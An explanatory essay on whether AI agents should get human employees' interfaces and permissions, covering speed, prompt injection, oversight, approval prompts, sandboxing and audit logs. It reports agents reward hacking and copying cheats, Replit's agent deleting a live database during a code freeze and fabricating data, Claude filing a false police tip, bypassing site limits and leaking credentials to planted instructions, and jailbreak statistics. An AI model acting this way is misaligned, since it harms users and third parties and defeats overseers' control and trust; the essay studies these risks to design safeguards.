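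An AI should do comfortably better with a command line than with a screen if the command line has everything it needs. On OSWorld, where success rates were nearly equal, GPT-5.5 took 14.7 more steps per task by screen. Li and colleagues counted steps, not seconds, but in OpenComputer each of GPT-5.4's screen steps took 16.5 seconds, and its average task took about five minutes. If the extra steps on OSWorld took as long as those in OpenComputer, they would add about 67 hours per 1,000 tasks.

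With newer agents, a screen-only rule can add much less time. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task. A thousand tasks would take about 25 hours by screen, so the rule couldn't add more than that even if the alternative were instantaneous. If another interface halved the time, as it halved the number of steps for GPT-5.5, the rule would add about 12 hours.

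Human interfaces can waste more time on longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of tasks, Astra scored 75.0% at a higher reasoning setting and took an average of 914 seconds per task. That is 254 hours per 1,000 tasks, so halving the time would save 127 hours. This saving is a rough estimate, because the halving comes from a different model on shorter tasks.

Part of the delay comes from how agents use the screen. Astra usually sends its actions in batches. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted it to one action per reply, at its highest reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds, adding nearly 16 hours per 1,000 tasks. A rule that made agents act one click at a time, as people do, would be the closest equivalent in office software to the cap on AlphaStar's actions. It would slow agents considerably more than a rule that only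 required them to use the screen.

A faster computer wouldn't remove the delay. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the desktop's processing time from about 13 seconds per task to a third of a second, but Astra's total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds because screenshots now arrived before the program had finished responding. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, the agent got a screenshot that didn't show it and took another 5.8 seconds to ask for a second one. Most of the time is spent on the model's thinking and waiting, so reducing the number of steps helps more than speeding up each step.

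These are hours of machine time, and a firm can run many agents at once on separate virtual desktops. An extra minute per task may not matter for overnight work, but it matters more if the agent has taken over Dana's screen while she waits to use it. The choice of model can also affect the bill more than the interface does. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best OSWorld score in almost the same time for $0.11 a task, compared with $0.71 for Astra.

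Human interfaces slow an AI most on repetitive work, and these losses don't show up in averages over single tasks. An agent can change one supplier's address on screen in a minute or two, so a command would save little time. But if a supplier's new postcode affects 3,000 old records and the program has no button for changing them together, the agent has to open and save each one. Even at 20 seconds per record, that takes almost 17 hours, while one command could change them all in seconds.

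## Whether permissions that are safe for a person are safe for an AI

A command that corrects the postcode in 3,000 supplier records within seconds can put the wrong postcode in all of them just as quickly. Dana also has permission to edit those records, but her firm has never worried about it, partly because it would take her days to corrupt that many by hand.

The harm a permission can lead to depends partly on how fast the account's user works, whom they believe, what they know without instructions, and what they could lose. An AI agent differs from a clerk in each of these respects, though the differences don't always make the agent more dangerous.

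### Speed and copies

Suppose Dana misunderstands the firm's new discount rules and overpays every invoice from that day on. The damage before anyone notices is roughly:

wrong payments = payments per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone notices

A clerk who misunderstands how to pay invoices, and gets all ten she handles each hour wrong, makes 80 wrong payments in an eight-hour day. GPT-6 Astra took about 90 seconds per task in the screen tests by Aggarwal and colleagues. If an agent with the same misunderstanding paid invoices at that speed, it would make about 320 wrong payments in the same eight hours, and ten copies of it would make about 3,200.

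This is one of the easier problems to fix. The accounting program can limit the agent to 80 payments a day so that it can't do more damage than Dana, although the firm then gives up most of the speed it wanted. Speed also helps with repairs, since the agent can restore 3,000 spoiled postcodes as quickly as it spoiled them. But the agent can't take back a payment or an email, so a cap matters most for actions that nobody can undo.

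Copies of a model are harder to deal with because ten copies that read the same discount rules will probably misread them in the same way, whereas ten clerks make different mistakes and one may catch another's.

Agents can also learn from one another to cheat on a task to pass an automated check, which is called reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in all. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat faced a new problem without examples, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

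People also learn bad habits from their colleagues. Copies are easier to correct, because a change to the agent's instructions reaches all ten at once, while a firm has to retrain clerks one by one. Copies may not raise the average number of mistakes, but they make the worst day worse, and firms set permissions largely with that day in mind.

### How easily someone can talk it into something

Criminals were fooling clerks with false notices of changed bank details long before AI agents existed, so the fact that planted text can fool an agent doesn't by itself show that the agent is a greater risk than Dana. An agent can even do better in some ways. For example, it can check the account number on every invoice against the firm's records without getting tired.

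But an attacker can practise on an agent in a way he can't on Dana. If he knows which model the firm uses, he can often buy access to the same one, try thousands of wordings in private and send only the one that works. He can also put the text in a form Dana would never see, such as white letters on a white page.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, reports on a competition from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models' safeguards. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

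These figures are only a rough guide to the danger for an agent in a browser. The competitions collect jailbreaks, in which the user persuades a model to break its own rules, as well as prompt injections, and the published rates don't separate the two.

Sending 100 invoices costs almost nothing, so even the lowest rate leaves a determined attacker with decent odds. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would work would be 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. At 2.8% per attempt, it would be about 94%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again.

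Gray Swan also tests separately for planted text, which it calls indirect prompt injection. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on this test, while attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". Since 94.3% of 15 isn't a whole number, this probably means that 94.3% of the attacks worked at least once in 15 tries. If so, it would be unsafe for a firm to let that model read a stranger's invoice and change bank details in the same session.

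### What colleagues know without a rule

Dana's account lets her look at the payroll, but she knows not to check what her manager earns. She also knows not to empty a shared folder just because it's full. Her firm never wrote these rules down or narrowed her access to match them, because it could rely on her judgement.

One of Gray Swan's tests shows what can happen without that judgement. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers' tools reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent had the permission it needed, and the deletion did free up space.

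Many people have done the same to a shared drive. New employees don't know the unwritten rules either, which is one reason firms often give them less access at first and widen it later. An AI agent's training data contains far more about office work than any new employee has read, but the agent may know nothing about the particular office it works in unless somebody puts it in the instructions.

An account may be able to do more than its user can see on the screen. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* points out that when the controls behind an application are weak, an agent's mistakes can reach well past what staff see on their screens. A permission that has caused no trouble for ten years may be safe, or people may never have thought to use it.

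### Nothing to lose

An agent can't lose its job or go to prison for misusing its permissions. Punishing one employee also warns the others, but Vaid's experiments suggest that such warnings don't work well on agents either. Most agents still copied a teammate's cheat when the only change was to label it "rejected" instead of "accepted". In a separate test, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

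On the other hand, companies threaten people with punishment because people have reasons to steal that an agent lacks, such as rent to pay or a grudge about a missed promotion. Fear of punishment also leads employees to hide their mistakes. And a firm can withdraw every copy of a bad agent within minutes, whereas dismissing one bad clerk can take months.

The firm that runs an agent and the company that sells it also have something to lose, so they have good reasons to prevent harm. But they usually aren't watching when the agent acts.

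An agent's lack of a personal stake probably makes little difference to ordinary mistakes, because the fear of dismissal doesn't stop anyone from mistyping a number. It matters much more where the threat of punishment is almost the only thing that keeps people from misusing a permission.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. Replit hadn't fully separated the development database from the live one, so an agent working on the code could also delete live data.

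The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted the database and made up data to cover the error. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back. The OECD's entry, which has an AI-generated summary, lists permanent data loss, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

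Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". A language model will produce a reason when someone asks for one, so the explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion should "never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and live databases and improved its tools for restoring data. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan changes with the user but can't touch live code.

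Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that the database could not enforce. Human programmers also delete live databases by accident, which is why software companies normally keep development and live databases separate. In that sense, the permission was unsafe for anybody. But a person clearly told to change nothing would be less likely to delete the database, and much less likely to invent data afterwards. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the incident doesn't show how often a current agent would do this.

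### Amazon blames the permissions

The second incident happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and the Financial Times reported it the following February. An engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

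Amazon disputed the newspaper's account. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. The Decoder reports that the region is in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error", because someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that an engineer can take on). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

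Amazon also told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default. The engineer's role, however, had "broader permissions than expected".

The newspaper's unnamed sources said that Amazon had given its AI tools the same permissions as staff but had not required the approval that staff's work usually needs, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second outage affected AWS.

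Of the three incidents, this one most directly tests giving an agent a person's permissions. Amazon is right that the role was too broad for anyone, and an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But Amazon's statement covers only that possibility, and it is more useful to ask how often engineers would do it. Rebuilding from scratch is sometimes a reasonable repair, but most engineers would probably check who was using the service first.

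Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It is in a better position than almost anyone to count such mistakes, but it gave no figures, and it sells Kiro to other companies.

Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which makes sense whether the role or the AI was the problem. If it was the role, the review limits the damage that anyone using a badly configured role can do. If it was the AI, the review applies to agents a check that people already had.

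### A police form that anyone can use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and told the White House and each agency about them.

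The sensitive form was for tips about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a page about a killing in Philadelphia.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude was instructed never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. In the tip, Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

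*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the tip went to a public site where people can share information about unsolved killings. Claude had the same permission to use the site as everyone else on the internet. There was no account to restrict, and no engineer had a role that was too broad.

A form like this stays useful because most people wouldn't invent a witness to a murder, and anyone who did might face prosecution. A person hired to try out random web pages would almost certainly have skipped this one, even without a rule against it. Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was sensible, but it had a gap, as such lists always will. A ban on all forms would have closed the gap, but it would also have stopped Claude from using many sites' search boxes.

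People send the police false tips too, and the police plan for them. Their system marked the agent's tip as spam, and no investigator acted on it. The department was angrier that the incident took two months to detect and report, a delay it called "unacceptable". TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports that the department also wants AI companies to restrict their models. It has little choice but to ask them, because it can't restrict the models itself without making its tip form harder for real witnesses to use.

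Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describe more serious cases, in which agents went beyond the limits of security tests and affected real organisations.

### "AI" covers very different models

A firm that sets one policy on whether AI agents may edit supplier records assumes that the agents are similar enough to share a rule. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, part of the tracker it launched in December 2026, counts against this assumption. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, five times per variant. Cheating included tampering with the scoring software and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

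| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The individual figures are imprecise, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also wrote the scenarios to detect cheating, so the rates might be quite different for a month of ordinary invoices. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. None of this could plausibly explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

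Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that cheated most, matched GPT-6 Astra's best score on OSWorld for less than a sixth of the price. A purchasing department that looked only at ability and cost would have good reason to choose it, and would then be giving it Dana's permissions.

The developer's name doesn't reliably indicate how often a model will cheat either. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor in 4.1%, while Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. An account keeps its permissions when the supplier replaces the model behind it, so a cautious firm would record which model version it had approved and test again after every change. The agent token that South and colleagues propose already describes the agent, so it would be a natural place to record the version.

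Firms already set each person's permissions based on the job, the person's references and how their first few months went, so no company has a single set of permissions for humans.

A rule for all AI agents still makes sense for some permissions. Models rank differently on different risks. The newest Gemini models did well against planted text but worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest on cheating. Every model in the November competition failed at least occasionally. The firm can reasonably withhold a permission from all models if one wrong action could ruin it, at least where the models read outside material. For reading purchase orders, the firm would do better to judge each model separately.

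### How developers restrict their own models

AI developers have also been taking permissions away from their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which followed the summer's security incidents, describes a classifier (software that sorts actions into categories) that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

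*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, no longer provides internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

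The people who run these tests can presumably open a browser whenever they like. So the companies that know the models best don't assume a permission is safe for a model just because it is safe for their staff.

The restriction isn't a judgment on the agents that customers use, which still browse the web. Models in training are unfinished, and developers often test cyber abilities with the usual safeguards switched off. Before restoring access, Anthropic wants to confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these", a condition that concerns the monitoring rather than the model.

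### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published data on how often people and AI agents go wrong when they do the same work with the same permissions. That data would settle much of this argument.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, including 622 of destructive actions and 237 of unauthorised access. It rates 121 reports as severe and nearly four-fifths as negligible or minor. An AI model classified the reports, which are unverified. The reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because no one knows how many tasks agents finished without trouble in the same period.

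Some rates are also available for AI, but there is no human figure to compare them with. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its model Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a task can take many. At 20 completions per task, the rate could be as high as one task in 500. Office workers might well get around restrictions more often than that.

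A proper study would give clerks and agents identical accounts and the same invoices, including a few frauds and a few tempting shortcuts. It would record each mistake, how much money it lost and how long it took someone to notice. The size of the losses matters as much as the number of mistakes, since an agent that made half as many mistakes as a clerk could still be the greater risk if one of its mistakes emptied the firm's account.

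Rare, serious errors are hard to measure in people. If someone makes n payments without a serious error, we can be about 95% confident that their true error rate is below 3/n. To show that Dana makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 payments, the firm would need 30,000 payments in a row without one, which would take her about a year and a half at ten an hour.

Ten copies of an agent, each handling 40 payments an hour, could get through the same number on a test system in just over three days. The firm could do this before giving the agent any real permissions, and repeat it whenever the model changed. The result would depend on which invoices the firm included in the test, and an attacker would look for one it had left out.

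## Whether people can supervise an AI as it works

No test covers every invoice an agent will process, so firms also want somebody to supervise it as it works. Some supporters of human interfaces consider easier supervision the best reason to accept a slower agent. If Dana's agent works on the same screen she uses, she can follow each step without learning anything new, and she can take over the mouse when something looks wrong. Using the screen also slows the agent down, which gives her time to notice problems.

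### Three seconds a file

Suppose the firm asks the agent to delete 10,000 old invoice scans, and the agent gets the cutoff date wrong. If it clicks through the files one at a time, at three seconds each, the job takes eight hours and twenty minutes. Dana walks past after ten minutes, sees this year's invoices disappearing and stops the agent after it has deleted 200 files. Through an API, the agent may delete all 10,000 with one call, before Dana has time to notice the mistake.

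But screens have "select all", which a capable agent would probably use, and it could then empty the folder in three or four actions. Even if it didn't, few people would watch a screen for the eight hours the job would take. If Dana starts the job at five and goes home, every file is gone by 1:30 in the morning. If she checks once an hour, she can lose 1,200 files between checks.

The delay is useful, but it doesn't have to come from the screen. The firm could cap the agent's deletions at 20 a minute, just as it could cap its payments. That limit would keep the pace the same even if the agent used "select all". Or the firm could keep deleted files in a recycle bin for a month, which would give Dana far more than eight hours.

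*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists five practical ways to oversee a screen-using agent: a preference for reversible actions, a preview of the plan, confirmation of risky steps, a way to pause or take over, and an explanation of each action. Of these, only taking over requires an interface that a person can operate.

### What people notice when they watch

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a system that shows the agent's browser live and lets the user take over. Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got the wrong result on one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

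In the failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two. That partly supports the case for human interfaces, because the screen showed the correct number, although the participant didn't look there.

Running three tasks at once made mistakes more likely, but most participants said they would want to do other things while the agent worked. The researchers later built a clearer display for checking finished work. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

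Watching an agent work helps with some problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising screen-using agents often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, which helped them avoid manipulative web pages. But eight participants said they kept switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

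Errors are much harder to catch when the work appears to have succeeded. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the faulty code passed the automatic checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

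A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task done correctly came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how fast attention fades.

An attacker can exploit this trust. Li, Dai and colleagues tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed that the agent was misleading them (*Are You Sure?*, 2026).

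Supervisors may also get worse at supervising over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect agents to an old problem known as the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails. If Dana stops paying invoices herself, she may gradually get worse at spotting suspicious ones. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation.

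### How much harm fits through a narrow interface

A narrow interface might limit harm even if nobody is watching. A blogger, billjackson7, in *Interface-bound agents #2*, explores this idea with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system. The agent receives information through its sensors at some rate R_in, in bits per second, and sends out actions at a rate R_out. In the simplest version:

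y(t) = Cx(t)

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x is the state of the world, y is what the agent's sensors report about it, and u is the output the agent chooses. The matrix C represents the agent's sensors, B its actuators (whatever turns its outputs into effects), and A how the world changes by itself. However intelligent the agent is, it can only infer anything about the world that y leaves out, and it can only affect the world through B.

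An agent's input rate limits how quickly it can learn about the world, and its output rate limits how much detail it can specify each second. A click on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid picks one of a million positions, which conveys about 20 bits. An agent that clicks once every three seconds therefore outputs roughly 7 bits per second, whereas a single API call can easily contain thousands of bits.

But an agent might widen its interface by getting more out of its sensors, for example by recovering sound from the vibrations in a video, or by persuading a person to install more cameras. The author hypothesizes that an intelligent agent will generally widen a narrow interface, then use the extra ability to widen it further. The author presents all this as exploratory and admits to being new to control theory.

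A bigger problem for the argument, which the essay acknowledges as an exception, is that an agent may not need a wider interface to cause harm. It could design a dangerous virus and email the design to a laboratory that makes DNA to order. At an ordinary typing speed of 40 words a minute, a 500-word email takes twelve and a half minutes. In Dana's firm, one line telling a colleague that a supplier's bank account has changed could be enough to get the colleague to pay the wrong account.

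A slow interface limits damage that takes many actions, such as deleting files one by one. But the number of bits an agent can send per second doesn't measure the harm it can do, because a click on "Delete all" contains no more information than a click on "Cancel". To prevent damage from a single message, a firm needs permissions that restrict whom the agent can write to or require a check on what it writes.

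### Approval prompts

Dana can have the agent stop and ask for permission instead of watching everything it does. An *approval prompt* is a request for a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies six choices in designing one: what the person approves, how broad each approval is, what triggers the request, which answers are available, how to reduce fatigue, and how much to show about the action. Dana's prompt might appear for any payment above $1,000, show the payee and the amount, and offer "allow once", "always allow for this supplier" and "refuse".

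People nearly always approve the actions an AI agent asks permission to take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

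Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, a model that checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

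The company published these figures while making that automated reviewer its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But even if they had caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still have approved most of them.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. It probably helped that they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language.

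For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less certain than the pattern of approvals.

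Many users also avoid approval prompts. Of the 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the script will do.

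People who approve one step at a time can also miss what the steps add up to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tries to fix this by changing the evidence people see when they approve an action. Asking people to approve a whole plan may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests people read the plans.

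### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner, whose tests exposed the gap between ChatGPT's two modes, also surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They classify each system by how the user states a policy, how the system turns that policy into an internal rule, and how it enforces the rule.

Suppose Dana writes "never pay anyone new". Her policy is in ordinary language, but other systems have users set policies through a fixed menu, structured rules or program code. A model might turn her sentence into a list of approved payees, and the accounting program could enforce the list by checking every payment against it. Some systems instead use a second model to judge each action, or ask the user.

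Twelve of the 21 proposals are designed to reduce the user's work, eleven base their rules on formal methods, and twelve enforce their rules without relying on an AI's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

The commercial agents were better at letting people change their minds, but they mostly either questioned users constantly or relied on an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. Claude created an email draft without asking even though its permission was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's technical log marked the action as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, off by default, but it covered every tool in the session at once.

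Since those tests, Anthropic has moved further towards automated review. In August, it became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, so for many users another model now reviews each step. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

### Watching the agent or limiting it

Fixed limits don't depend on a person paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that limits which folders an agent can change and which servers it can contact. Both limits are needed because a hijacked agent with open network access could send out a secret key, and one with open file access could tamper with the system and escape the sandbox. Within these limits, the agent rarely has to ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

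The two methods fail in different places:

| What goes wrong | A person approving each step | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to upload the payroll to an unknown site | Catches it if paying attention | Block it |
| An employee pastes in an attacker's instructions | Probably misses it | Block it if the files or the destination are off limits |
| The agent sends files to an attacker's account on an approved service | Probably misses it | Miss it unless they also check the account |
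| The agent pays a real supplier for goods that never arrived | May catch it | Miss it |

The second and third rows come from real cases at Anthropic. In a security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing an inconspicuous request for the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 attempts. Requiring the employee's approval might not have helped, since the employee already trusted the instructions.

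In the other case, a planted file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's file-storage service. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network limit let it send the files to the attacker's account there. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose key each request used.

Limits also can't ensure that an agent does only what Dana meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners handle permission requests, reports that agents did more than people had asked while staying within their permissions. An automated reviewer can catch some of this. Anthropic's reviewer is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. In an early test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer missed 17%. In those cases, it usually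 identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues for giving agents narrow access and having a human review their work before it goes live. The writer had found Claude Code's permission prompts annoying and often incomprehensible, and had started giving blanket permission. One reader objected that a capable enough AI could break out of its sandbox or persuade the reviewer. Anthropic has already seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

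Limits on what an AI can do are better than supervision for preventing anything that must never happen, because they work the same way on the first action and the thousandth. They also leave people free for the few decisions that need judgement. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to work somewhat like this. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who did much of their supervising before the agent started, by restricting it and planning with it, and did more after it had finished.

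### Messages that people can read

When several agents share a job, they usually write to each other in ordinary language. People can read these messages, but the agents may not need them. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text in a store called a KV cache. One agent can pass this cache to another instead of writing a message that the other would have to process.

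Exchanging caches instead of text can bring large gains. Cache-to-Cache, a method from 2025, trains a translator between two models' caches. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) made the translator much smaller and, in early experiments, exchanged information 8.5 times faster than by text. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) needed no extra training, and the receiving model began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner. In one setting of *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), exchanging caches beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and models.

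Better scores don't prove that the second model used what the first one sent. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) tested how much the messages' content mattered by changing it, and found that similar overall gains could have quite different causes. So even the researchers running the exchange can't tell from the results alone what passed between the models.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, estimates that internal states carry a thousand to ten thousand times more information per step than text. It describes a common compromise in which agents use ordinary language for final answers and justifications but exchange internal states in between. Dana could then read the agents' conclusion but not the exchanges that led to it. If the agent that read the supplier's PDF passed on a planted instruction, she couldn't find it in the messages.

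Readable text is also imperfect evidence. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still describes reasoning traces as one of the best tools for spotting misaligned behaviour, but warns that monitoring them may lead agents to hide messages in code. A person or a program can at least compare a readable message with what the agent then did. For Dana's invoices, a faster exchange would save seconds, which doesn't justify losing that check.

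## Whether records show who did what

A firm can check an agent's messages against its actions only if it has a record of those actions. Suppose a signed supplier contract disappears from a shared folder and a manager has to find out why. The manager would use an audit trail, a record that should show who or what deleted the file, on whose authority, after what instruction, and with what effect.

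He also needs a reason to trust the record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody could confidently answer such questions about most agent systems now in use.

### One deleted file, three log entries

Dana asked her agent to delete the old drafts in the Harlow folder. The agent mistook the signed contract for a draft and deleted it too. The file server's record of these deletions depends on how the agent signed in.

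If it used Dana's login:

```
14:03:07 user=dana action=delete
  file=/harlow/contract.pdf result=ok
```

If it had its own account:

```
14:03:07 user=agent-07 action=delete
  file=/harlow/contract.pdf result=ok
```

If it held a delegated credential that named both of them:

```
14:03:07 actor=agent-07 for=dana grant=2281
  action=delete file=/harlow/contract.pdf result=ok
```

The grant number leads to the authorisation server's own record of what Dana allowed, say deleting files in the Harlow folder until 6 p.m.

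| What the manager wants to know | Dana's login | Agent's own account | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what deleted the file? | Dana, or anything using her login | Agent 07 | Agent 07 |
| For whom? | Unclear | Unclear | Dana |
| With what permission? | All of Dana's | All of the agent's | Grant 2281 |
| What had Dana asked for? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What was lost? | Only the file's name | Only the file's name | Only the file's name |

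The entry under Dana's login is the most dangerous because it looks complete. The firm could discipline her for a deletion she never saw. She could also delete a file herself and blame the agent, and the firm couldn't prove her wrong from the log.

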